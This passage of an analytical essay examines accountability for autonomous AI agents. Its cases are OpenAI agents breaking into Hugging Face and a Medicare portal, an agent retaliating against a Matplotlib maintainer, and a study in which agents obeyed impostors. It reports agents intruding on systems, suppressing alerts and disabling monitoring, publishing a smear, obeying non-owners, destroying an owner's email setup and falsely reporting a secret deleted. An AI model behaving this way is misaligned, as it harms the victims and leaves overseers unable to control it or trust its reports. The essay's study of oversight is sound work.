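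California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable". This wording treats the agents as the company's instruments and anticipates the defence that nobody could have predicted what they would do. The June alert will probably be important evidence on that point.

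The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its own policies and resisted subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's report, however, the company's own alert on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether OpenAI's monitoring contributed to the discovery.

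OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be

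$$80\times \$2{,}500\times 2=\$400{,}000$$

By comparison, OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past activity, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A court could count violations differently and arrive at a much larger penalty. But the penalties may matter less than the other orders California wants, which would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

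OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules but a weak defence of OpenAI's conduct in June, because other companies' failures don't explain why its staff let the run continue.

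The Associated Press also reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a serious problem for any design that relies on software supervisors, because the agents can remove both the check and the evidence that it failed.

The Iowa Attorney General has joined a coalition demanding more transparency from OpenAI. Arizona has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that allegedly entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Arizona hadn't decided whether to bring charges. In the California case, no court had ruled on the allegations by late November.

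### Tests run with an outside firm

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests itself, so it could not blame a partner. Meta's agents caused trouble in tests run with the evaluation firm Irregular, and Meta blamed the firm's misconfiguration. Google confirmed intrusions in tests with the same firm.

An evaluator that sets up a test environment badly should explain the mistake and correct it, but that doesn't excuse the developer, which supplied the model and chose who would test it. The owner of a system that the agents entered would have hired neither company and couldn't tell from outside which of them made the mistake. The neighbour whose ceiling the insurer's agents ruined is in the same position, so a rule that lets her claim from either company would help the system's owner too.

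These tests give critics of divided supervision better evidence than the Hugging Face breach does, because a second organisation joined the chain and Meta pointed to it to explain the failure. Meta's explanation may well be correct, but the victim can still be left with no one who accepts responsibility for the whole event.

### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the Australian government describes the impact as low.

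Responsibility for oversight was divided between OpenAI, which ran the agent, and Services Australia, the government agency that ran the portal. Neither noticed the intrusion at the time. OpenAI found it during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email.

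Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until it sent an email on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It therefore knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before reporting it.

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Services Australia also had no special procedure for handling the warning.

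Kwon told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers, he said people were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The security team told other security staff, but nobody seems to have had the job of telling the government.

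OpenAI accepted responsibility more clearly here than it did over Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". Sam Altman had declined to attend, but Kwon could speak for the company, answer follow-up questions and commit it to telling affected parties sooner, which no agent could do.

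Some evidence suggests that OpenAI kept that commitment. The week before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Public pressure probably helped too, but we can't tell from one quick report how much each contributed.

The formal consequences are less certain. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. By October it was also considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law. The government may require companies to report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI says it would welcome.

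The Australian public also had to wait for an explanation. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since attackers could have exploited the details. But Services Australia, which was entitled to an explanation from OpenAI, was also trying to control when everyone else got one. The prime minister revealed the breach later that month, and the government released the emails in November only after a senator asked for them.

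### An agent whose principal stayed anonymous

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change. Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the new code take part in submitting it, and none had. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy.

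Shambaugh found out about the post quickly because the agent linked to it in the discussion of its code. He could complain to the agent, and it apologised, but it kept proposing changes to other projects. An agent's apology has little value if nobody behind it has to change anything. Shambaugh couldn't find out who was running the agent, or whether that person had ordered the attack.

About a week later, someone anonymously claimed to be the operator. They described the agent as a social experiment, said they had mostly left it alone, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh had no way to check this account. If it is true, the operator could have overseen the agent but chose not to; otherwise, a human used the agent to attack a volunteer.

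Matplotlib could reject the agent's code under its rule, but it couldn't make the agent's operator answer for the post. The operator explained the agent's conduct voluntarily and faced no known penalty. Some of the identity schemes propose that each agent have a verified owner, which would have given Shambaugh someone to hold responsible. This requirement would also make it harder to run agents anonymously for legitimate reasons, so a platform might keep the owner's name private unless someone made a serious complaint.

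### When everyone knows who owns the agent

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't always settle who is responsible. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up agents in a live laboratory environment and gave them email accounts, file storage, long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own machines. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers made ordinary requests and tried to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

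The agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners, even though they had information about who their owners were. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents tend to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. In one test, a researcher took the owner's display name on Discord. The agent detected the impostor in a channel it shared with the real owner because the account's identification number was wrong. But when the impostor opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the impostor as its owner and followed damaging instructions.

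In another case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email setup to keep the secret from its owner. This left the owner without a working email system. The agent reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the email provider's server.

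Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault but leave the question open. The researcher made the request, and the agent chose an extreme way to carry it out. The owner hadn't restricted who could give the agent orders, the developers of its software let it run any command, and the provider had trained the model. Leaving the question open is reasonable because each party contributed something different and no rule had established in advance who would bear the loss.

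Artzt and deVadoss would probably hold the owner accountable first, for putting the agent to work without limiting its authority. That seems right for a company that lets strangers instruct its agents, but harsher on a private user who assumed her agent would obey only her. The software's developers could have prevented the problem for every user by making the agent check account numbers before following instructions.

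The study was exploratory, and the researchers were deliberately looking for failures, so its 11 case studies show that these failures can happen but not how often they happen in ordinary use. The models are now several generations old, but the question of responsibility depends less on the model, because someone would still have to decide whose orders a better agent should follow.

### Comparing the cases

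| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned oversight | OpenAI's monitoring tool, on-call staff and incident leaders | OpenAI for the agent; Services Australia for the portal | An anonymous operator |
| Noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | The volunteer it attacked |
| Time taken | 9 days from the break-in to identifying OpenAI's agents | Up to 54 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia | Noticed quickly; about a week until the operator came forward |
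| Accepted responsibility | OpenAI admitted its agents' role and missed signals | OpenAI apologised to parliament | The agent apologised; the operator stayed anonymous |
| Consequence by late November | Model shut down; lawsuits with no ruling | Government investigations and faster reporting | No known penalty |
| Position it mostly supports | Built-in supervision needs a human or organisation that acts on it | A human or organisation must answer | A human or organisation must answer |

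The Hugging Face breach doesn't fully support any one position. OpenAI was an identifiable company with a great deal to lose, and the breach still happened. Automatic shutdown might have prevented it, although OpenAI hasn't published how many harmless tests its new 30-minute rule would interrupt. The critics are right that information about the message board got lost between the responders and their leaders. But responsibility didn't disappear, since OpenAI had to explain itself and now has to defend itself in court.

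The Medicare case supports the demand for an accountable principal more clearly, because only OpenAI could reveal the intrusion and explain the delay. But that accountability can depend heavily on the company's willingness to come forward, since Australia might have had nobody to question if OpenAI had kept quiet.

These cases can't show how often any design fails. Two of the three involve OpenAI, which found the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to search its records. It has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A company that searched less thoroughly would find fewer incidents and look safer. Incidents that a monitoring agent or an alert human stops early rarely become news, so public cases may make overseers look worse than they are.

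OpenAI's agents were also running in research settings without the usual safeguards, while an insurer would normally buy a finished product. The insurer's agents might fail more often but less dramatically, by misreading policy exclusions rather than breaking into systems. Nobody would publicly announce a refused claim for a kitchen floor, and the policyholder might never learn that an agent had made the decision.
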